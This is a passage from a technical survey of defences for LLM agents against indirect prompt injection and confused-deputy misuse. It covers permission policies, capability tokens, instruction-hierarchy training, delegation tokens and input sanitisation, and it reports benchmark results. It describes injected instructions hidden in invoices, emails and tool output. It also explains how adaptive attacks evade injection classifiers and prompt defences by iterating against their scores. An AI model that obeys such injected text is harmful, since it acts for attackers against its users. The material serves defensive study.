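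Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Progent applies narrowings automatically, but any other change is an expansion and requires approval. The limit on Slack posts therefore takes effect automatically, while the new to-do list tools need approval, as would a tool that sends the inbox's contents elsewhere. The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, even if the injected text has manipulated the model that writes the policy.

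With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low rates are therefore due mainly to how well the model wrote its policies, and the approval rule contributed little. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged and zero when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

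*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hostile tool results may lead its update mechanism to loosen those policies. The solver can detect the loosening, but it can't determine whether the user would want it. In the example, allowing the tools for Alice's list and allowing the tool for stealing the inbox would both be expansions prompted by an email, so the approver has to tell them apart.

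**MiniScope**, by Zhu and colleagues, relies on what services already publish about which OAuth scopes allow which API methods, instead of asking a model to write rules. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, where a scope goes above another if it allows every method the other allows. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that would cover it, and the user decides whether to grant any new ones. MiniScope then checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the real credential, which the agent never holds.

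Finding the smallest set is difficult because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope treats it as an optimisation problem. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) · x(v), where cost(v) is the number of methods that scope v allows. Each planned call must be covered by at least one selected scope.

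Counting methods is a crude way to measure risk, because it rates a scope with one method for deleting emails as less risky than a scope with ten methods for reading them. Developers can use a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set of permissions is unique. If two sets are both sufficient and neither contains the other, the risk measure determines which one the user sees.

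The solver did better than language models at finding the smallest set. Three commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found it in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks the agent completes with it. They argue that it does not affect ordinary tasks, because these stay within the granted permissions. MiniScope does not check arguments, so once a user has allowed the agent to send email, the agent can send it to anyone. MiniScope would not have stopped the change of payout account if the user had already granted the relevant scope.

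*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities in the operating-system sense. The agent must obtain a signed token for each call, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. Each token is tied to one agent, session, action and resource, and it soon expires. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and is good for one payment. To send money, the agent must also hold a valid token for reading the balance.

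Before it issues a token, AgentCap checks where the sensitive arguments came from. The person who writes the policy marks the recipient of a payment as sensitive. They also mark each source of text as trusted, like the user's request, or untrusted, like the free text in a transaction record. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses the payment. The user can therefore pay somebody new by naming them in the request, whereas ScopeGate would require the operator to add that person to a list first.

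AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which falls by 30% after every refusal or other anomaly. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274 after the first three anomalies. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third. This contains an agent that keeps trying forbidden calls, but injected text that provokes three refusals could also stop the agent from doing its proper work.

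Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark for injected instructions. The last column shows the fall in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without AgentCap | Successful attacks, with AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
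| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

AgentDojo has 97 tasks without attacks, so the losses there are 3 tasks with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few tasks could be partly chance. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o affected only the agent's written answer. Others used an argument the policy had not marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field the policy had not marked as untrusted.

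Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo. Without attacks, a GPT-4o agent completed 68.04% of the tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap. With Progent, it completed about 13 fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. They found that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. Shi and colleagues had reported no such loss with GPT-4o. Each team has an interest in its own system, and the difference in their results suggests that how much generated policies reduce task completion depends heavily on the setup.

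AgentCap had an advantage in this comparison because its designers read the task descriptions before writing a policy for each domain, although they did not change the policies once the test runs began. A company that writes rules for a general assistant can't read the requests in advance.

### Whether the policies are worth the work

Zhu and colleagues object that writing secure policies takes expertise, and that rules fixed in advance often don't fit the varied tasks people give agents. McKerchar adds that companies have abandoned trials of agents because the restrictions left the agents unable to do anything useful. Even experts make mistakes when writing policies. AgentCap's policy for a customer-service agent included a tool for deleting customers that the agent could never have used, because two rules contradicted each other.

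Software can find such mistakes before they cause harm. AgentCap's analyser detected the contradiction before deployment. It also looks for combinations of permissions that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it outside. McKerchar suggests first running a policy engine in a mode that only logs its decisions, so that a company can see which legitimate calls the rules would have blocked and correct the rules before enforcing them.

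Another reply is to make refusals less costly. Progent and AgentCap both return the reason for a refusal to the agent, which can then try another way to finish the task. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to approve. MiniScope keeps its permissions deliberately coarse for a similar reason. Zhu and colleagues fear that users who have to approve every recipient will soon approve everything without reading. (A later section discusses how well human approval works.)

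Having a model write the policy saves the most labour, but it conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule. His argument is strongest against policies that a model writes or changes after reading untrusted text. It is weaker against a policy based only on the user's request, which third parties have had little chance to influence. The model may still misjudge what the task needs, and the user may have pasted an untrusted email into the request.

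*Authority Is Not a String* takes this middle course. A model predicts the permissions a coding task will need, and the surrounding program validates the prediction and uses it as the upper limit on permissions for the whole task. Both steps happen before the model sees any text from the code repository or any tool output. *Beyond OAuth* also derives narrow permissions from the user's wording. In tests on AgentDojo and an OpenClaw installation, its method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Surapani and colleagues caution that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may produce broader permissions than the user intended.

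The objection about labour is weak for an agent with a narrow job. The shop's assistant needs strict rules for only two arguments, the order number and the refund amount, and ordinary code can take the limits for both from the order database. A general assistant that handles email, files and payments has many more sensitive arguments, and its operator can't foresee every legitimate value. The operator could still write strict rules for payments and account changes, where a wrong call does the most harm, and accept broader permissions for reading a calendar.

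## Why an approved caller does not make an action authorised

A caller check and a tool scope can both work as designed and still allow an action that was not requested by anyone entitled to it. The standard example comes from a 1970s computer system with no language model.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX.

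The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. One user found out the file's name and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because of its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

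The user had the right to run the compiler, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The user had no right to overwrite BILL, but the system never checked the request against the user's own rights.

Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and finds a fault in each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write in SYSX, because somebody with proper access might want output there. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence.

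The problem arose because the compiler's authority came from two sources, the user and the licence. The licence was meant for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them.

The licence is an example of ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides from the program's identity or role whether to allow the action. The name BILL carried no permission, so when the user supplied it, the permission came from the compiler's licence. Many agents work the same way. The shop's assistant puts an order number in a call to the refund tool, and the tool's standing credential works for any order number, whoever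 suggested it.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could open a file under the user's authority. The request for BILL would then have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the change did not extend easily to rights over things other than files.

Hardy preferred capabilities in the operating-system sense, which are tokens that grant access. The compiler would hold one token for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user who may not write to BILL would have no token for BILL to give the compiler.

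Capabilities are harder to use well in an agent than in the compiler. Different parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right token to each. An agent's model chooses the call after reading text from several people. If the model also chooses the token, it can again use the wrong authority for a call, so ordinary code has to choose the token.

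### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the confused deputy as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of permissions, where a pair (x, y) in R means that x may access or influence y. A logged-in user has started a task, and the agent is about to access some target. The access is a confused deputy attack if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

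In one example, a user asks an agent for the salaries of all employees. The user has no right to access the human resources database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own access right on behalf of someone who lacks it.

The formula leaves out the words "on behalf of", but they are essential. Tymshare's compiler properly wrote to STAT during a user's run, even though the user had no right to that file, and under the formula alone that write would count as an attack.

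The shop is a harder case. In the access matrix given earlier, the support agent has a right to the refund service and customers do not, but the agent's job is to issue refunds for customers. Every correct refund would therefore meet the condition. The shop can avoid this by defining rights more precisely, so that a customer is entitled only to a refund on her own lost parcel, up to the price she paid. Only refunds that nobody should receive would then meet the condition. How well this works depends on the permissions the operator has written down.

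The condition also covers only cases in which the caller lacks the right. In an indirect injection, the caller may have every right the agent uses, while whoever wrote the injected text has none. Siu and colleagues define indirect injection separately, as a case in which the agent follows an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

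### Why caller control is not enough

The argument against relying on caller control has three premises:

1. An agent's actions depend on everything it reads.
2. People who are not callers wrote some of that text.
3. The model does not reliably distinguish their text from the caller's instructions.

If all three are true, an approved caller can start a run in which the agent carries out an action that somebody else chose.

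The first premise describes how ordinary agents work. Siu and colleagues write the choice of the next action as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ).

Here f is the model, p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is the agent's memory. The symbol ~ means the model draws the action aₜ from a probability distribution, and anything in the request, the record or the memory can change that distribution. Memory also lets text affect later runs. If the shop's assistant saves part of a delivery note on Monday, that text can influence how it treats a different customer on Friday.

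Most of the text an agent reads has little effect on its actions, and developers can make some decisions independent of that text. For example, a program can fix the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. The premise is therefore true of the common design but not of every design.

Whether an agent reads text that its caller didn't write depends on its job. An agent that handles email, web pages or customer records reads a lot of it, while one that only rewrites its caller's own paragraphs reads none. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool, such as an inbox, is often both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of untrusted text.

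They therefore recommend keeping two diagrams of a system. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to them, and the provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can go. The shop's delegation graph has no path from the courier firm to the refund service, but its provenance graph shows the courier's notes entering the model's input. A caller check covers the authority shown in the delegation graph, so it cannot detect the influence of those notes.

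### Training models to rank instructions

The third premise is the most disputed, because developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some sources of instructions priority over others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results.

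They define the rule as a process of elimination. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, starting from the top. At each level, the rule sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it doesn't conflict with any higher-priority one. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse a user's request for it.

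Each training task contains a high-priority instruction, a gap for a lower-priority message, and a short program that grades the response. A second model writes the lower-priority message to try to make the model being trained break the instruction. It tests the message on that model and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The training then rewards the model being trained for following the high-priority instruction. Some tasks only look forbidden, so the model can't get high rewards by refusing everything.

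OpenAI applied this training to GPT-5-Mini. On average across 16 tests, the share of responses that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted their attempts, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also reached the top score on an internal test of injections against agents. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where evaluators' preference for its answers over those of OpenAI's older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

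These results show that models give some weight to where an instruction comes from. Against the adaptive human attackers, the failure rate fell by about two thirds, from 36.2% to 11.8%. But 11.8% is still too high for a payment system's only safeguard, and attackers can usually try more than once.

The figures come from OpenAI's own tests of a small model, and larger or newer models may do better. Mellafe Zuvic's tests, described earlier, found large differences between models. However, OpenAI's injection test for agents used a fixed set of attacks, so a perfect score is little evidence that a model can resist attackers who adapt. Other tests have also differed from real use. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), the earlier benchmark IHEval gave models ready-made tool calls and results, so the models never chose tools in a working environment.

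*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can fail: it can overlook an instruction, notice conflicting instructions but rank them wrongly, or reason correctly and then give a response that breaks the rule. Long conversations make these failures harder to study, because many turns may separate a rule from the instruction that conflicts with it, and an agent's run can be just as long.

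An agent that obeyed the ranking perfectly could still take an action the user did not authorise. Suppose a user asks an agent to list overdue invoices, and a line in one invoice tells the agent to email all the invoices to an outside address. The agent can do both, so the two instructions do not conflict, and the ranking, taken literally, allows the email.

A developer could close this gap by giving the agent a higher-priority instruction never to take orders from tool results, but this would stop it from doing some things users want. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe on a website. The agent should follow the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though it comes from an unauthenticated source.

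A weaker version of the third premise therefore holds. Training makes models better at distinguishing sources, but operators can't yet rely on that ability to decide whether to allow a harmful action. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. An occasional mistake is tolerable in an agent that sorts support requests, but much less so in one that pays suppliers.

### Why a fixed tool scope is not enough

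Strict limits on an agent's tools don't remove the need to control who calls it, because the same action can be right for one caller and wrong for another. Siu and colleagues describe a customer who asks a service agent to explain the company's pricing algorithm, which the agent has been instructed to keep secret. An internal auditor might have a good reason to make the same request, but a rule based only on the action would have to treat both callers alike.

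Suppose two people share an agent, and only one of them is entitled to a certain action. If the agent's fixed scope includes the action, the other person can have the agent perform it. If the scope excludes the action, the agent can't perform it even for the person who is entitled to it.

Separate agents for the two groups would solve this, as described earlier for customers and staff. But if each of a thousand customers may see only her own orders, the shop can't sensibly run a thousand agents. Instead, ordinary code would take the account number from the login and restrict every order lookup to that account. This works well, but the scope is no longer fixed and now depends on the result of the caller check.

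The argument does not apply to a personal assistant with a single owner, since there is no second caller. A fixed scope can still be too broad, because the owner's tasks differ. For example, the assistant should delete files when she asks it to clear out old ones, but not when she asks for a summary of them.

Siu and colleagues conclude that whether an action is secure depends on its context, which includes the user's request, what has happened so far, the authenticated sources and everyone's permissions. They require that the agent still be pursuing an allowed task and that the action serve that task. The instructions behind the action must come from authenticated sources, unless the action serves the task anyway. Any information the agent passes on must go only where the permissions allow.

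### The caller's rights, the agent's rights and the task

An example shows why the caller's rights and the task's limits both matter. A company has a finance agent that employees can call. One employee is allowed to read invoices and send email. The agent is allowed to do both, and also to read salaries, because it does other work for the human resources department. The employee asks the agent which invoices are overdue. The agent will show the answer on her screen, so the task requires only reading invoices.

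The three sets of rights are:

- the caller's rights, C = {read invoices, send email}
- the agent's rights, A = {read invoices, send email, read salaries}
- the task's limits, T = {read invoices}

The employee, out of curiosity, also asks for her colleagues' salaries. A supplier has hidden an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to email all the invoices to an outside address. The table shows which actions the company's software would allow if it checked only the agent's rights, if it required both the caller and the agent to have the right, and if it also applied the task's limits.

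| Proposed action | A only | C ∩ A | C ∩ A ∩ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, for the task | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read salaries, at the caller's request | allowed | refused | refused |
| Email the invoices out, as the supplier's text instructs | allowed | allowed | refused |

Limiting the agent to rights that the caller also holds blocks the salary request, because the employee has no right to read salaries. It would also block an injected instruction to read them. But the employee may read invoices and send email, so this limit allows the injected email. Injected text can still make the agent use any right that the agent and the caller share. Limiting the agent to what the task requires blocks the email, because listing overdue invoices doesn't require sending one.

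Now suppose the employee asks the agent to email the list to the company's accountant. The agent now needs permission to send email, so a limit only on the type of operation would again allow the supplier's instruction. The limit has to specify the accountant as the only permitted recipient, and a check on each call's arguments has to enforce it.

The limits may also have to specify who can choose an argument. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe website tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. Buying the ingredients is the task, and the agent has to pay with some card. They nevertheless call this a violation, because only the user should choose the card. Their formal condition on sources is too weak to catch it, since it accepts an instruction from any source if the action serves the task. Their separate condition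 on information flow might catch it, if the permissions say that the website may not supply values to the payment service. (The next section covers how a system can keep track of who wrote each piece of text.)

The intersection rule has limits. Applied to every action, it would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from writing its statistics, since users had no right to write to STAT. A program needs some rights for its own duties, and ordinary code should decide when it uses them. The rule would also stop the shop's refunds unless the shop counted a refund on a lost parcel among the customer's rights. The agent must also still hold enough rights to serve every possible caller, and a bug in the code that computes the intersection may give a caller or an injected instruction access to all of those rights.

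### Passing rights along a chain of agents

The invoice example has one agent, but agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. The last agent in the chain then makes the call, and the service that receives it has to determine whose rights apply.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a standard way to pass on this information, called token exchange. It extends OAuth, the system of access tokens described earlier. In the finance example, it could work as follows:

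1. The employee logs in, and the finance agent receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends this token to an authorisation server, along with a second token that identifies the agent itself. It says which service it wants to use and may ask for a particular scope.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token for that service. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
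4. The agent presents the new token to the accounting service, which can see that the agent is acting for the employee.

If the finance agent passes the job to a reporting agent, the reporting agent can make another token exchange. The new token names the employee as the subject, the reporting agent as the current actor and the finance agent as an earlier actor.

The standard distinguishes this arrangement, called delegation, from impersonation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, so the service can't tell her from the agent. The agent's rights may still be narrow, but the service's records will show the call as hers. A request without a token for the agent can produce only impersonation.

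Token exchange can carry the caller's rights to the service, but it does not guarantee that those rights become narrower at each step. Jones and colleagues say that the new token may have a narrower scope, and they suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the decision to each authorisation server. The safer rule is that each agent in the chain may pass on only rights it has received, so Rₖ₊₁ ⊆ Rₖ, where Rₖ is the set of rights at step k. The last agent then can't have more rights than the user granted, even if injected text controls it completely.

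The record of earlier actors also has limited use. The standard forbids a service from considering these actors when it decides whether to allow access. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard does not define how to preserve and validate the delegation path over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent, across several kinds of token, an agent acting for a user. Both documents are drafts.

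A simpler but riskier design lets each sub-agent use its own credential. Suppose the reporting agent has an account that can read both invoices and salaries. An employee asks the finance agent for a breakdown of staff costs, and the finance agent passes the request to the reporting agent. The salary database receives a valid call from the reporting agent and returns the data. The finance agent had the employee's identity, but the database never received it and so couldn't apply her rights. This makes the reporting agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

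The company also loses accountability, because the database's log records the reporting agent and not the employee. If the company withdraws the employee's access, the reporting agent's credential still works. Token exchange does not completely solve this last problem. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one. Giving the new token a short lifetime limits how long it can remain in use.

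### Testing delegation without trusting the model

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines how well existing software protects such chains, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes the paper's standard if the agent still can't exceed the rights that someone delegated to it, can't use a stolen credential from another program, and leaves a record of who authorised each action. This standard usefully avoids the dispute about training because the result does not depend on how often the model obeys injected text.

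They consider four threats: injected text leads an agent to misuse its rights, a token is stolen, an agent gains rights its task does not need, and a sub-agent with overly broad rights is compromised. They first built a simple agent system in which every agent and tool shared one powerful credential and the model decided what to allow. All four attacks succeeded. The design made this inevitable, so it is more interesting to ask how closely real frameworks resemble it.

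They looked at four products in their default configurations. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of two other agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation specification. None of the three frameworks had built-in protection against any of the four threats. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit.

MCP did somewhat better because it binds each token to one server, which partly protects against stolen tokens, but it does not require rights to narrow when one agent delegates to another. These judgements depend on how one reads the specification, and the paper is not entirely consistent. One of its tables lists MCP as having partial support for revocation and none for audit records, while another lists the reverse.

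A specification also helps only if servers follow it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers tested in the study had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between the agents and their tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token. The token can't grant more rights than the previous one, works only for the agent that receives it, and soon expires. The broker checks the token before every tool call and records the chain of delegation. If someone revokes a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

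The broker blocked all four attacks and eleven others aimed at its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

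Most of these figures confirm that the code works as designed. The average of 1.5 is the size of the sub-tasks in the simulation, and an attacker could do more if the sub-tasks were larger. The tests used no live model, and the broker has not been connected to any of the frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test. They also report one attack that succeeds, in which the attacker uses a stolen token by also presenting the victim's program identity.

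The broker can stop a confused deputy only when the misuse goes beyond the delegated rights. It checks each call against the rights in the token but doesn't check why the agent made it. If a sub-agent may email anyone, the broker will allow it to email a stranger on an injected instruction. The broker's protection against injection therefore depends on how closely the delegated rights match the task.

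### Working out the limits of a task

However, users rarely state the limits of a task. An employee who writes "sort out the overdue invoices" might want a list, reminders or payments. Somebody or something has to decide which rights T should contain, and if a language model decides, it can make mistakes.

The framework by Siu and colleagues includes a function that extracts the objective from the user's request and others that judge whether the agent's actions serve it. They treat these functions as oracles that always give the right answer, and say that building accurate versions remains an open problem. In practice, a developer might use formal rules or another language model as a judge, but a judge that reads the same injected text as the agent could also be misled by it.

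Several systems described earlier partly address this problem by deriving permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two more. CaMeL works out the steps and data flow from the user's request and confines the agent to that plan. PAuth derives a description of the expected operations, so that a service can check whether a value in a call came from a legitimate step or an injection. None of these systems resolves ambiguity in the user's request.

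The operator can sometimes avoid the inference. The shop could put a "report a missing parcel" button next to each order. When a customer presses it, ordinary code receives both the task and the order. This suits routine work much better than the open-ended requests that people make to a personal assistant.

When the system has to infer T, the intersection rule limits the harm a mistake can do, because C ∩ A ∩ T is always a subset of C ∩ A. If the inferred limits are too broad, the agent may do more than the task needs, but never more than the caller and the agent are both allowed to do. If they are too narrow, the agent will fail to finish the job or have to ask for more rights, as in Progent. For payments and deletions, where a mistake can do serious harm, a system can start with narrow limits and ask for more rights as needed.

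Requests are hardest to handle when the user deliberately lets someone else's text determine the actions, as with the to-do list from Alice in the Progent example. The system has to read Alice's email, then decide which of its instructions come from her and how much authority the user meant to give her.

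## Input sanitisation and the authorship of what an agent reads

A system must identify which text came from Alice before it can determine how far an agent should follow her to-do list. Caller checks and tool scopes cannot establish this. A developer who also wants to control the text can remove suspicious parts or withhold what certain people wrote. Alternatively, the developer can let the agent read everything and then restrict what it may do.

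### Triggering an agent and being read by it

OpenClaw has separate settings for who can trigger the agent and whose text reaches the model. The first, "trigger authorization", consists of the pairing codes, allowlists and mention gates described earlier. The second, "context visibility", covers text that the gateway adds to a message, such as a quoted reply, the earlier part of a thread or the details of a forwarded message.

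Suppose an owner has approved one member of a group chat, a colleague, but not another, a stranger. The gateway ignores the stranger's messages. Then the colleague replies to one of those messages and mentions the agent. His reply passes the caller check, and by default the gateway sends the quoted message to the model with it. The model now reads what the stranger wrote, although the stranger still can't trigger the agent.

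The owner can change which extra text the gateway keeps. Under the default setting, "all", the gateway keeps the extra text as it arrived. Under "allowlist", it keeps only text from senders who pass the allowlist checks. A third setting, "allowlist_quote", does the same but also keeps one message that the caller has explicitly quoted.

If someone reports that the model can see a stranger's quoted text, OpenClaw's developers treat the report as a "hardening finding", and not by itself as a way around the security controls. An earlier page of OpenClaw documentation warned that allowlists are "not a universal redaction boundary", but added that some channels did filter extra text by sender, for example in Slack threads and in replies on Matrix, another chat system.

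Both of those filters had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.4.2 let strangers' messages from a Slack thread into the model's input when an approved user replied. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41376* describes a similar flaw in Matrix threads and replies. The Slack flaw has a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10. This seems reasonable, because a stranger's message does no harm until the model acts on it, and the agent's tools determine how much harm it can then do.

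These settings apply only to chat messages, not to the web pages and emails that an agent may also read.

### What sanitisation removes

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers run an agent automatically when something happens in a code repository, such as when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request). Almost anyone can open an issue in a public repository. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a pipeline that sanitises the titles, descriptions and comments that reach the agent. Ordinary code applies the pipeline's seven steps before the agent starts.

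1. *Mentions.* On GitHub, an @ sign followed by a username notifies that user. The pipeline puts mentions in code formatting, so nobody gets a notification if the agent repeats the text in a comment.
2. *Bot commands.* Phrases such as "fixes #123" make GitHub link one item to another automatically. The pipeline puts these in code formatting too.
3. *Markup tags.* The pipeline replaces the angle brackets around HTML and XML tags with parentheses. A browser then won't run a script tag, and outsiders can't imitate the tags that many developers use to separate the parts of a prompt.
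4. *Links.* The pipeline keeps only secure links to GitHub and to domains the workflow's author has allowed. It replaces links to other domains with "(redacted)". An attacker could otherwise use a link to carry stolen data to an outside server.
5. *Unicode.* Some characters from different alphabets look the same on screen. The pipeline normalises them, so an attacker can't use them to disguise a name or address.
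6. *Size.* The pipeline cuts off text after half a megabyte or about 65,000 lines, which stops an outsider from flooding the model's input.
7. *Control characters.* The pipeline strips out invisible codes that change how a terminal displays text. An attacker could use them to hide a passage from a person reading the same text.

Every step checks for a pattern of characters. A polite sentence asking the agent to include a settings file in its reply passes through all seven steps unchanged, because it has no tags, links or strange characters and is far below the size limit.

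An eighth step couldn't easily fix this. It would have to detect instructions by their meaning, and bug reports are full of instructions for reproducing faults and requests for changes. Deleting them all would remove most of what the agent needs to read.

### Classifiers and adaptive attacks

Some developers therefore use a classifier, a separate model that scores text for signs of injected instructions and blocks it if the score is too high. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four such classifiers by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Three were small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks, and the fourth was Google's proprietary Model Armor. The paper explains that developers usually test such defences on a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response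 to the defence.

In their automated attack, a program tried candidate texts and received the classifier's verdict and confidence score for each one. A language model then rewrote the candidates, and the program tried again. More than 90% of these attacks succeeded against three of the classifiers, and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem.

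Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes. A classifier given only the note can't determine whether the user wants the agent to do what the note describes. A stricter threshold would catch more of these notes but would also block more legitimate ones.

Other kinds of defence failed in the same way. Two methods, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to make the user's task or the trusted text stand out. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained specifically to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

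These tests gave the attacker large computing resources, and the classifier tests also provided a confidence score that a real attacker might never see. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether an attack was possible, not what resources it would require. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who had less information than the program. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. The shop is unlikely to face 500 attackers, but it can't assume that no skilled person will try to attack it through its contact form.

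*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of combining classifiers. It cites a separate study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested, and concludes that developers should combine detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. The failure of combined classifiers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues is only partial evidence against this, since at least three of those classifiers worked in much the same way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* also observes that the defences that survive tend to depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

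Newer models also resist injections better without any classifier. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that produced more than 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* reports 272,000 attempts in what appears to be the same competition, with success rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates exclude attacks that a user would have noticed.

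Low success rates per attempt also add up. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report of an adaptive test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which 4.7% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in most cases.

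### Filtering by author

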